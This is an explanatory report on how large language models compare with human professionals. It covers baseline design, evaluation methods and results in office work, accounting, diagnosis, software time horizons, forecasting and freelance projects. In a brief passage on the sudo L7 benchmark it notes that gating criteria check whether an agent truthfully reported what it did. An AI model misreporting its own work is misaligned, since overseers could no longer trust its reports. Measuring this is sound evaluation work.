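# How close large language models are to human achievement in professional and creative work

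## What does it mean for a model to reach human level?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and now often images, to produce text and operate software tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using files, programs and the web. People now give these systems work that only people did until recently, such as financial forecasts, legal memos, software repairs and short stories, and ask whether the results have reached "human level".

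In machine learning, reaching human level usually means beating a human baseline, the measured performance of a sample of people on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the model. Researchers treat a problem as solved once the best system does this working alone, as Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. This standard works well for a board game, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. An audit or a novel has no final score, and much of the disagreement about current models comes from people measuring performance in different ways.

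### Achievement, ability and intelligence

Achievement is the quality of finished work. Ability is what a person or model can do across many tasks, and any single piece of work is only a sample of it. Calling a person or model intelligent makes a further claim about what underlies that ability. Achievement and ability can differ in people too. A student can hand in a perfect proof by copying it, without being able to write one, and a skilled surgeon can sometimes operate badly.

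Researchers who measure ability keep it separate from achievement. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention and reasoning, and propose testing AI systems on each. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a disputed term that roughly means a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can.) They look only at what a system can accomplish, not how, but they warn that such tests cannot replace evaluating the system on the actual work it will do. A reader can check a contract for errors without settling the separate dispute over whether good work is evidence of intelligence.

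A model's score also reflects the instructions, tools and software it usually works with. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, though they admit this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This is less of a problem when measuring achievement, since nobody marks an accountant down for using a spreadsheet. But changing the set-up can change the score. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's collection of test tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) raised the GPT-5 model's win rate by five percentage points, largely by telling it to check its files more carefully.

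### Which people, which tasks, under what conditions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with what access and effort. Changing any of these can change whether the same system meets the standard.

Whether a model has reached human level depends on which people it is compared with, and the right choice of reference group is disputed. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. One psychometric definition of AGI that Aguilera Briones discusses uses the well-educated adult. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited working professionals with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and fourteen on average. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in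 designing machine-learning experiments, uses the most demanding standard of the four, the best attempt by any of the specialists who tried each task.

The widest comparison group is everyone alive, and Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) try to build a scale for it in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. An item's difficulty is −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), where *p* is the share of the world's population that would solve it. With B set to 10, a question that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can solve is at level 3. This makes "human level" a position on a distribution rather than a single threshold. The scale's weak point is its data, because nobody has given these tests to a sample of all humanity. Romero and colleagues instead use a language model to extrapolate from the groups who did take them.

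The same generation of models can be above people on some tasks and below them on others. Romero and colleagues collect examples from 2024 and 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts averaged about 70% and the leading models 85–88%, while on one set of agent tasks the best systems reached only 50–70% of human performance. Those scores are now out of date, but the comparison still depends on which tasks are chosen. The tasks in GDPval, for instance, leave out work that depends on talking to other people, on proprietary software or on extensive tacit knowledge. Each task also comes with its full context written down, whereas in a real job finding out what the client wants can take up much of the week. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less of that context.

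The conditions of a comparison include the time, tools and help people get, and whether they can try again. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where agents build AI applications for a simulated business user, two people attempted the same tasks within a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. The specialists in TasteVal had the same computing budget and AI coder as the systems under test, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This restriction isolates what the person contributes, though AppSci-Bench's conditions are closer to how many people now work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that comparing people with machines answers only one question, and that evaluators should also measure what the two achieve together.

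### Reliability, novelty and desirability

Even with the people, tasks and conditions fixed, "good" can mean several things. Three properties matter most for professional and creative work.

Reliability is how consistently work is correct across repeated attempts and changed conditions, how serious the errors are, and whether the producer signals them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow this breakdown from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and they measure reliability separately from average accuracy because agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. To measure consistency of outcome, they run an agent several times on each task, take its success rate *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0, while one that always succeeds on half the tasks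 and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are right 50% of the time, but an employer could make good use of the second by giving it the tasks it can do. Average accuracy also counts a formatting slip and a deleted database as one failure each.

Novelty is how far an output differs from what already exists or from what others would produce. The usual starting place is the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to their creator and ideas that are new in all of history. Calculus was new to Newton whether or not Leibniz discovered it first. For language models, *Creative Priming* (2026) treats originality as the distance between a response and a reference set of responses. The choice of set matters a great deal, because a short story may resemble nothing in print and still be almost the same as the other stories a model writes when a thousand people send it the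 same request.

Desirability is how much the intended readers, clients, patients or colleagues value an output. It includes qualities beyond correctness, such as structure, style and appearance, which the expert graders in GDPval often weighed alongside accuracy. In that 2025 comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for the look of its documents and slides, and GPT-5 for following instructions and getting calculations right.

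Work can fail any one of these criteria while meeting the others. A tax return can be correct and welcome without containing a new idea. A legal brief can be original and delight the client but rely on a case that does not exist. A proof can be sound and original but not desirable, because the theorem interests nobody. There is also some evidence of a trade-off between originality and usefulness. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between the two ratings for answers to a standard creativity test, in which the task is to think of new uses for an everyday object. The correlation is moderate and comes from one rather artificial exercise, but it is a reason not to assume that a stranger answer is a better one.

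Creativity combines these properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), the definition that psychologists call standard has two conditions: a creative product must be new, and it must also be valuable, which different writers gloss as useful, effective or fit for the task. Novelty alone won't do because, as Kant remarked, there can be "original nonsense". Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, turn the two conditions into a formula:

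C = U<sup>α</sup> × O<sup>β</sup>, with α + β = 1

Here U is usefulness and O is originality, each between 0 and 1, and the exponents set their relative weight. An aeroplane made of cinderblocks is original but cannot fly, so O = 1 and U = 0. A plain average would give it 0.5, but the formula gives it 0. A reinvented wheel, which is useful but wholly unoriginal, also gets 0.

Philosophers have challenged the standard definition in two ways. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, deny that value is necessary. Berys Gaut and others add the condition that a creator must be an agent, meaning a being that acts, so a beautiful and unique snowflake is not creative. This second challenge bears directly on machines. Kim and Runco offer an optional extra factor for intention and authenticity, which they set to zero for anything an AI produces alone.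 Because the factors multiply, the total is then zero however good the poem, so using this factor settles the question before anyone reads the work. The two-part definition leaves the question open. It also suits the study of achievement better because, as *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) observes, originality and effectiveness can be judged from the output alone.

### Four ways to compare the work

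The oldest method is to give the model an examination made up of questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. Examinations are inexpensive and easy to mark, but they seldom test a finished piece of work, and a high score may mean less for a model than for a person. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system may score well without the ability the test is meant to measure if the questions or their solutions were in its training data.

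In a blind side-by-side comparison, judges assess actual work without being told who or what produced it. In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then rank unlabelled pieces of work by models and people. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Results are usually summarised as a win-or-tie rate, the share of tasks on which judges rate the model's work as good as or better than the person's. This rate slightly overstates the model's performance because it counts every tie in the model's favour. If two producers are equally good and judges call a tie one time in five, each will have a win-or-tie rate of 60%, so a model at exactly 50% is losing more often than it wins. Judges also disagree with each other, and pairs of human graders in GDPval agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues could not make the comparison fully blind, since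 OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The main limitation is that a win shows only that the model's work was better than the alternative, and both may have been poor.

Rubric scoring checks a piece of work against a list of requirements, the rubric, instead of comparing it with a rival's work. The resulting percentage shows how close a model is to human level only if human work is scored too, because professionals may not meet every requirement either. In *FinProBench* (2026), a set of 20 finance tasks, three agents scored about 70 out of 100. The professionals' own work scored 73.7, and the difference was within that score's margin of error.

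A claim that a model has reached human level also needs a rule for what counts as a pass. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, found that the leading agents met most of the rubric items even on tasks they failed. *sudo L7* (2026) applies a stricter rule to its 60 software-engineering tasks. Of its 1,287 criteria, 374 are gating, and an attempt passes only if it meets every gating criterion for its task. More than half of the gating criteria check something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent truthfully reported what it did.

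Scores also depend on who writes the rubric and who applies it. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human graders wrote their own rubrics for the same cases, and on one case their scores for the same work ranged from 0% to 100%. Many studies save money by using an AI judge, a language model that grades in place of a person. Some AI judges give higher scores than people do. One tested in iOSWorld gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from human graders.

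The last method is to judge whether a client would accept the work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Remote Labor Index* after they tried rubrics on freelance projects and found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. Their evaluators compare the AI's work with a freelancer's work for the same brief. They score it 1 if a reasonable client would reject it, 2 if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work and a reasonable client would accept it, and 3 if it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that score 2 or 3.

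This is the closest of the four to how people buy work, though trained evaluators judge on behalf of an imaginary client. A less obvious problem is that the freelancer's version is assumed to be successful, so the human gets a perfect record without being tested. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how much that can matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source software project, to review code without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it. They rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, even after an adjustment for the reviewers' own inconsistency. The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes included in the review, all of which the projects had previously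 accepted. METR cautions against reading the result as a fair contest, since human developers usually revise their code after feedback and the agents had a single attempt.

### What a sound human baseline needs

All four methods depend on a reliable human figure, which is often missing. Romero and colleagues report that reviews of the field have found small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models taking different versions of a test, and no statement of uncertainty. *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*, a 2025 paper by Kevin Wei and colleagues, is a main source for the remedies. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), draws on that paper in a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Most of the standard applies just as well to tests of accounting or fiction.

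A report comparing a model with people should first state how many people took part, what qualified them and how the researchers found them, because almost anyone can be called an "expert" and fifteen colleagues from one laboratory don't represent a profession. Ideally, the researchers calculate beforehand how large a sample they need to detect the difference they care about. People and models should also work under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues list the same instructions, response format and access to tools. If the conditions can't match, for example because people took a shortened test, the report should disclose the difference.

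Participants' motivation is easy to overlook. A tired participant on a flat fee may do careless work, which makes the model look better than it is. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to include how much time people had, how much they used and what they stood to gain by doing well. TasteVal paid each of its 24 specialists to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the relevant field before starting.

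A comparison between people and a model should account for uncertainty in both, because people's performance varies and a model may give quite different answers to the same request on different runs. In a hypothetical report by McCaslin and colleagues, fifteen experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scores anywhere in that range could be level with the experts.

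Whether a model reaches human level also depends on whether it is compared with the best human attempt or a typical one. In AppSci-Bench, the agent did worse than the better of two human attempts on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead overall, which puts the agent roughly level with a typical participant. Only two people took part, so it would be rash to rely on either comparison.

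### One set of outputs, three headlines

The methods can give very different results, as an invented example shows. A small company gives ten finance tasks to a model and to an experienced accountant. A second accountant compares each pair of results without knowing which one the model produced. A checker marks the model's work against a rubric of ten requirements per task. Finally, the owner decides whether she would accept the model's work without changes.

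| Task | Model against accountant | Rubric items met (of 10) | Would the owner accept it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reconciliation | Win | 10 | Yes |
| Expense policy | Win | 9 | Yes |
| Cash-flow forecast | Win | 8 | No: counts a loan twice |
| Board slides | Win | 7 | No: uses last year's sales |
| Lease summary | Tie | 7 | No: omits the break clause |
| Budget report | Tie | 7 | No: ignores the largest overspend |
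| Grant application | Tie | 6 | No: exceeds the page limit |
| Tax estimate | Loss | 5 | No: applies an expired rate |
| Stock valuation | Loss | 4 | No: values damaged goods at full price |
| Payroll check | Loss | 2 | No: misses two employees |

The model ties or beats the accountant on 7 of 10 tasks, meets 65 of 100 rubric items, and delivers work that the owner would accept on 2 tasks. These results could be accurately reported as "AI matches or beats accountant on 70% of tasks", "AI meets about two-thirds of professional requirements", or "AI fails to satisfy client on eight jobs out of ten".

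The cash-flow forecast shows how these measures of human level relate. The second accountant preferred the model's forecast because the human version ignored seasonal sales. The model's forecast met eight of its ten requirements, but the owner, who had taken out the loan herself, spotted the double counting at once and sent it back.

Small changes in the rules change the score again. The model gets 4 out of 10 if only outright wins count, and 1 out of 10 if it must meet every rubric item. Ten tasks are also very few. Even if they were a random sample of the company's finance work, a 95% confidence interval for the 70% would run from about 40% to 89%. The most important missing number is how many of the accountant's ten pieces the owner would have accepted unchanged. If it is nine, the model's two look dismal, but if it is three, they are hardly worse than what she already pays for.

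Real evaluations produce the same spread. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) tested three agents on 70 management-consulting tasks. Each piece of work received a score out of 100, half from former consultants' ratings on five criteria, each rated from 0 to 3, and half from a list of yes-or-no checks. Work counted as acceptable if it averaged at least 2.5 on the criteria with no zeros and passed at least 80% of the checks. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the highest average score, 61.4, but only 15.7% of its work was acceptable. The agents from Google and Anthropic averaged 52.6 and 38.5, and each produced acceptable work 12.9% of the time. The three agents therefore differed widely in average score but only slightly in how often their work was acceptable.

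## Do models match professionals on clearly specified tasks?

Models do best against people when someone else has already worked out what needs doing. The model and the professional both receive the files, the instructions and the format of the answer. On such tasks, the strongest models of 2026 equal or beat most of the people researchers have tested in accounting, software and forecasting, and a much older model did well against doctors. The implications for the professions are less clear, because researchers chose many of these tasks for being easy to hand over and mark.

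### Office work in 44 occupations

GDPval has the broadest coverage of these comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American gross domestic product and picked the occupations in each that have the highest total earnings and are done mainly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations range from compliance officers and social workers to film editors and estate agents. Experienced practitioners turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, and some come with dozens of files to read.

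The published scores come from 220 of these tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders compared each attempt blind with a professional's version. The first results came out in September 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, then about fifteen months old, won or tied only 13.7% of its comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. GPT-5 won or tied 40.6%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%.

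Those scores are out of date. GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues' test, by December 2025. In updated results that OpenAI presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, several models score above 50%, and the best wins or ties about 74% of the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that GDPval's public leaderboard has separate columns for wins alone and for wins plus ties, so two accurate reports about the same model can give different scores.

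Some of the early losses had trivial causes. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which a longer set of instructions eliminated. Part of later models' gains may therefore come from tidier documents. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, raises the opposite worry, that a model can score well with neat slides and spreadsheets even when the content is no better than the human's. That advantage disappears on plain text, but more than 80% of the work was in PDF, Excel and other non-text formats. Graders were right to count presentation, because clients care about it, but this makes a win-or-tie rate a poor guide to the quality of the analysis.

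Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts from the same occupations to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were on tasks it had lost to a human. Most often, the experts judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covered failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's version. If those ratings held for all of GPT-5's losses, about one in six pieces of GPT-5's work was unfit for use.

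Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what a model of this quality is worth to someone who has to check it. Suppose a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole job herself if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − *w*)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its work, H is the time the professional would need alone, and *w* is the chance that the model's work will do. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took under five minutes per task, which made it about 90 times faster than the professional if nobody checked anything. With *w* at 39%, its win rate in that analysis, T comes to about 360 minutes, so the professional finishes only 1.12 times faster than she would have alone. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, actually slowed her down.

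Putting 74% into the same formula gives a speed-up of about 1.85. Even a model whose work was always good enough would make her only about 3.6 times faster, because she would still spend nearly two hours reading each result. The formula leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake that gets past the reviewer and the time firms already spend checking human work.

GDPval's detailed prompts make the work easier than it would be in an office. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure, GPT-5 struggled to work out what was missing. But the model also gets only one attempt and can't ask questions or respond to comments, which probably lowers its score. Graders disagree too often to reliably separate two pieces of similar quality. Models won most often on tasks that take a person less than two hours,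 and less often as the tasks got longer.

OpenAI designed the test and sells some of the models on it, though a competitor's model came first in the opening round.

### Closing the books

The result in accounting was more lopsided. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals and sells the data they produce to AI developers, hired twelve licensed accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, calls them junior accountants, although they averaged about five and a half years in the job.

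Each accountant worked through four month-end closes, the routine in which a company settles its accounts for the month. They had to find the right numbers in the company's working files, do the calculations and submit a table of results. They scored about 37% on average, with individual attempts ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 made 20 attempts across the four closes and scored 100% on every one, taking less than ten minutes each time.

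Barton also scored earlier models on the tasks. GPT-4o got almost nothing right. OpenAI's o3 exceeded the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%. By the autumn of 2026, several leading models scored at or near 100%, while some cheaper ones, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still scored below the accountants. Mercor had set out to measure how much AI helps an accountant, but had to drop the question because a model working alone left no room for improvement.

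The accountants' 37% looks very low for licensed professionals, but the way Mercor built the tasks explains much of it. A benchmark is of little use to an AI company if its models already get everything right, so task writers look for problems that current models fail and make them harder if a model succeeds. In this case they added realistic requirements that were hard to spot and built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin most of the table.

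Small error rates compound when a task depends on many details. Suppose, for illustration, that a final balance depends on 30 details and an accountant gets each one right 95% of the time. She will get the balance right in about 21% of her attempts (0.95<sup>30</sup>). A model that gets each detail right 99.5% of the time will get the balance right in about 86%. Neither would seem careless to someone watching them work, but a difference of 4.5 percentage points on each detail becomes a difference of about 65 points on the final balance.

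Nothing in this process keeps the task within a person's reach, because the writers respond to the model's failures and can go on adding traps long after a person working alone would start to miss them. Barton notes that some benchmark tasks now take several experts tens of hours to build, so a single expert could not complete them without similar time and help. Models also improve each year, often at the close reading needed to avoid the traps, while people's attention stays much the same, so people may still fail tasks that models have learned to pass. Mercor's task writers knew their tasks were hard and expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so the participants did slightly better than predicted.

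Unlike accountants at work, the study's participants also had no colleagues to ask and no accumulated knowledge of the company. In practice, a second person usually reviews a month-end close. One task author told Barton that the traps were realistic, but that the conditions and the scoring "are what drove the results".

Barton puts the cost of each requirement met at $0.21 for Claude Opus 5 and $10.35 for the accountants, valuing their time at the median American accountant's wage. Much of that gap comes from the accountants' errors, because their figure includes time spent on answers that earned no credit. If they had met every requirement in the same time, their cost would have been about $3.80 per requirement, still about 18 times the model's. A firm that pays somebody to check the model's table would save less.

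Twenty perfect attempts are strong evidence about these four scenarios. But a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs down to about 83%, and repeated attempts at four scenarios are little evidence of how a model would do on others. Mercor sells benchmarks like this, so it has a commercial interest in how people see them, although Barton is frank about the study's weaknesses and writes that Mercor considered not publishing it. The result supports the claim that, when someone has specified the job and put the records in one place, a leading model finds the right figures faster and more accurately than these accountants did. That is narrower than the headline claim that AI now outperforms junior accountants.

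### Diagnosis

In a prominent medical comparison published in *Science* in 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, against physicians on a series of written cases and on the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. For the emergency patients, the model and two experienced physicians each read what the hospital had on file at several points in the visit and listed the likely diagnoses. Other physicians graded the lists without knowing their source.

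The model's lead over the doctors was largest at the first stage, when a nurse had seen the patient and little else was known, and the doctors caught up as more information came in. At that first stage, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close to it for about two-thirds of the patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. With only 76 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the model's figure is roughly 56% to 77%, so its lead over the better physician is uncertain.

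The model was given only written notes on real patients, and the nurse or doctor who wrote them had already decided what to ask and what to record. An emergency physician also sees the patient, and is often less concerned with naming the disease than with ruling out those that could quickly be fatal. However, o1-preview is several generations behind current models, so its score is probably a poor estimate of how they would do with the same records.

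In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, reported on a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits. Some clinicians had a GPT-4o system that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, while the others worked as usual. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the warnings. There was no clear difference between the groups in how patients said they felt afterwards. The study is good evidence that even an older model can catch clinicians' errors, but the clinicians stayed in charge throughout, so it didn't test whether a model could see patients by itself.

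### Software and time horizons

Software engineers have tested models more than accountants or doctors have, and the leading models now pass most of the older tests. METR addresses this problem by describing a model by the length of the tasks it can do. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures human time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

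The procedure, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, has two steps. METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. They have about five years' relevant experience on average. METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating its success to the human time:

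*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and *h* is the model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The exponent β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon will complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

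The best public model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. GPT-5, released that August, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In April 2026, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used harder and longer tasks in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

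In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its original tasks were unlike real programming. All the tasks could be scored automatically, none involved dealing with other people, and few penalized mistakes. METR's researchers had already listed these differences.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the complaint about the human times by rerunning METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical skilled people, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of ten hours could then be anywhere from about four to 23 hours.

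Some of the error understates the models' abilities. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so even when half the people who try a task fail, its length is based only on how long the others took. Accounting for the failures raised the models' time horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had put stronger people on its harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time. For now, the trend is better supported than any particular estimate in hours.

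The gap is even larger when the work comes from an employer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose quickly, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But on METR's curve with β at 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete nine in ten three-hour tasks, about twice as many as OpenAI's agents completed.

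Much of the difference may come from whose hours are counted. METR times people who have never seen the code, and compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. An OpenAI researcher already knows the project, and may finish in three hours what would take a newcomer days. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique of METR's chart and of forecasts based on it, cites an estimate that newcomers can take up to ten times as long. If a task that takes a researcher three hours took a newcomer 30, the same curve would predict 47%, almost exactly what OpenAI found. That match depends on a convenient choice of β and on the top of the estimated range, so it shows only that the two results can be reconciled.

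Naam doubts that the time horizons people infer from METR's data hold for work inside AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The inferred horizons are 33 to 41 times longer by his calculation, a gap too large for familiarity with the code to explain. His comparison is weakened by its reliance on horizons estimated from a general index of model ability instead of METR's direct measurements. He argues more convincingly that benchmark designers favour tasks a machine can mark, and so leave out much of what makes a job difficult.

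Agents' success also varied by task inside OpenAI. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, in which a new model learns from data, 35% of the time at launching them, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is an unusually fair way to compare models with professionals. Nobody knows the answers when the questions are set, so a model cannot have seen them during training. Forecasts are scored against what actually happens, so no graders are needed. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, runs a regular competition between AI forecasting programs, known as bots, and a team of its professional forecasters. The questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a given quarter, are narrow and have definite answers.

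*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the latest round. This is effectively a draw, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93% of the time by chance. A year or so earlier, the professionals had won easily.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
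|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons and has not been since. The last change in the table, from −1.25 to −0.26, is also too small to count as an improvement.

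The best bots drew with the best people, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so a person who picked a bot at random would have done much worse than the draw suggests. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the first four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

Bots have done better still in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines. A bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th out of 551 in the summer of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses. In late August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). The cup ended in September with AI in first and second place, the news agency AFP reported. De Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language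 models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the leaderboard is public.

A separate test, ForecastBench, has produced a similar result. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two were probably level.

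Part of ForecastBench is a weak test of both models and superforecasters because it shows them the current price in a prediction market. People in these markets bet on the outcome, and the price acts as a shared estimate of its probability. Anybody can get a good score by copying that price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A model can therefore match superforecasters on these questions without improving on the market's estimate, and superforecasters can score well the same way. Metaculus's head-to-head results are better evidence that the best bots have caught up.

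### What the tasks have in common

In all of these comparisons, someone else has done the first part of the job. Mercor's writers decided which figures the accountant should find, a nurse recorded the symptoms, and Metaculus worded the question so that everyone would agree on the answer. Others can also check the result against a list of correct figures, a later diagnosis or the news. GDPval is a partial exception because experts have to use their judgement, but even they have two finished documents to compare.

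Tests with checkable results also tend to overstate how capable a model is in general. AI companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded, as it can in coding and mathematics. The tasks that are easiest to use in a test are therefore also the ones on which training has helped most.

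METR has begun testing whether these abilities carry over to work that is harder to score, with mixed results. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. They are improving, though, and METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while those of a year earlier were clearly below it. Even in software, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

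None of the comparisons between people and models involved working with a colleague or a client. This makes the tasks easier for models, because it leaves out work such as finding out that a client wants something different from what she asked for, or persuading a reluctant manager to hand over records. It can also hold people back. The accountants in Mercor's study could not ask the bookkeeper why a number looked odd, which in many offices would have been the quickest way to find the error.

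## Can models complete whole projects to a professional standard?

Someone who takes on a whole project has to find the background material, work out what the client wants, operate specialist software and deliver something the client can use without repairing it. A specified task leaves out much of this work. Models usually fail at whole projects. In July 2026 the best model completed about one in six projects on the main test of freelance work, up from one in forty for the best agent in October 2025.

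Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes an office task from GDPval in which the model acts as an account manager who must send a prospective client a quote for medical equipment. The model is given the price list, can find the relevant standards through a web search, and has to produce a single spreadsheet. By contrast, one architecture project in the Remote Labor Index starts from a scanned property plan, site photographs and some measurements. The client wants a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. These all have to show the same room, so a wrong measurement in the plan also spoils the layouts and pictures.

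### Freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues assembled the index's 240 projects mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects come from 23 fields, including animation, architecture, product design, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

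Even these projects leave out part of the job. Each freelancer supplied a brief and files that contained everything the work required, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involved talking to the client or working in a team. A model that completed all 240 could therefore still be worse than people at a lot of remote work.

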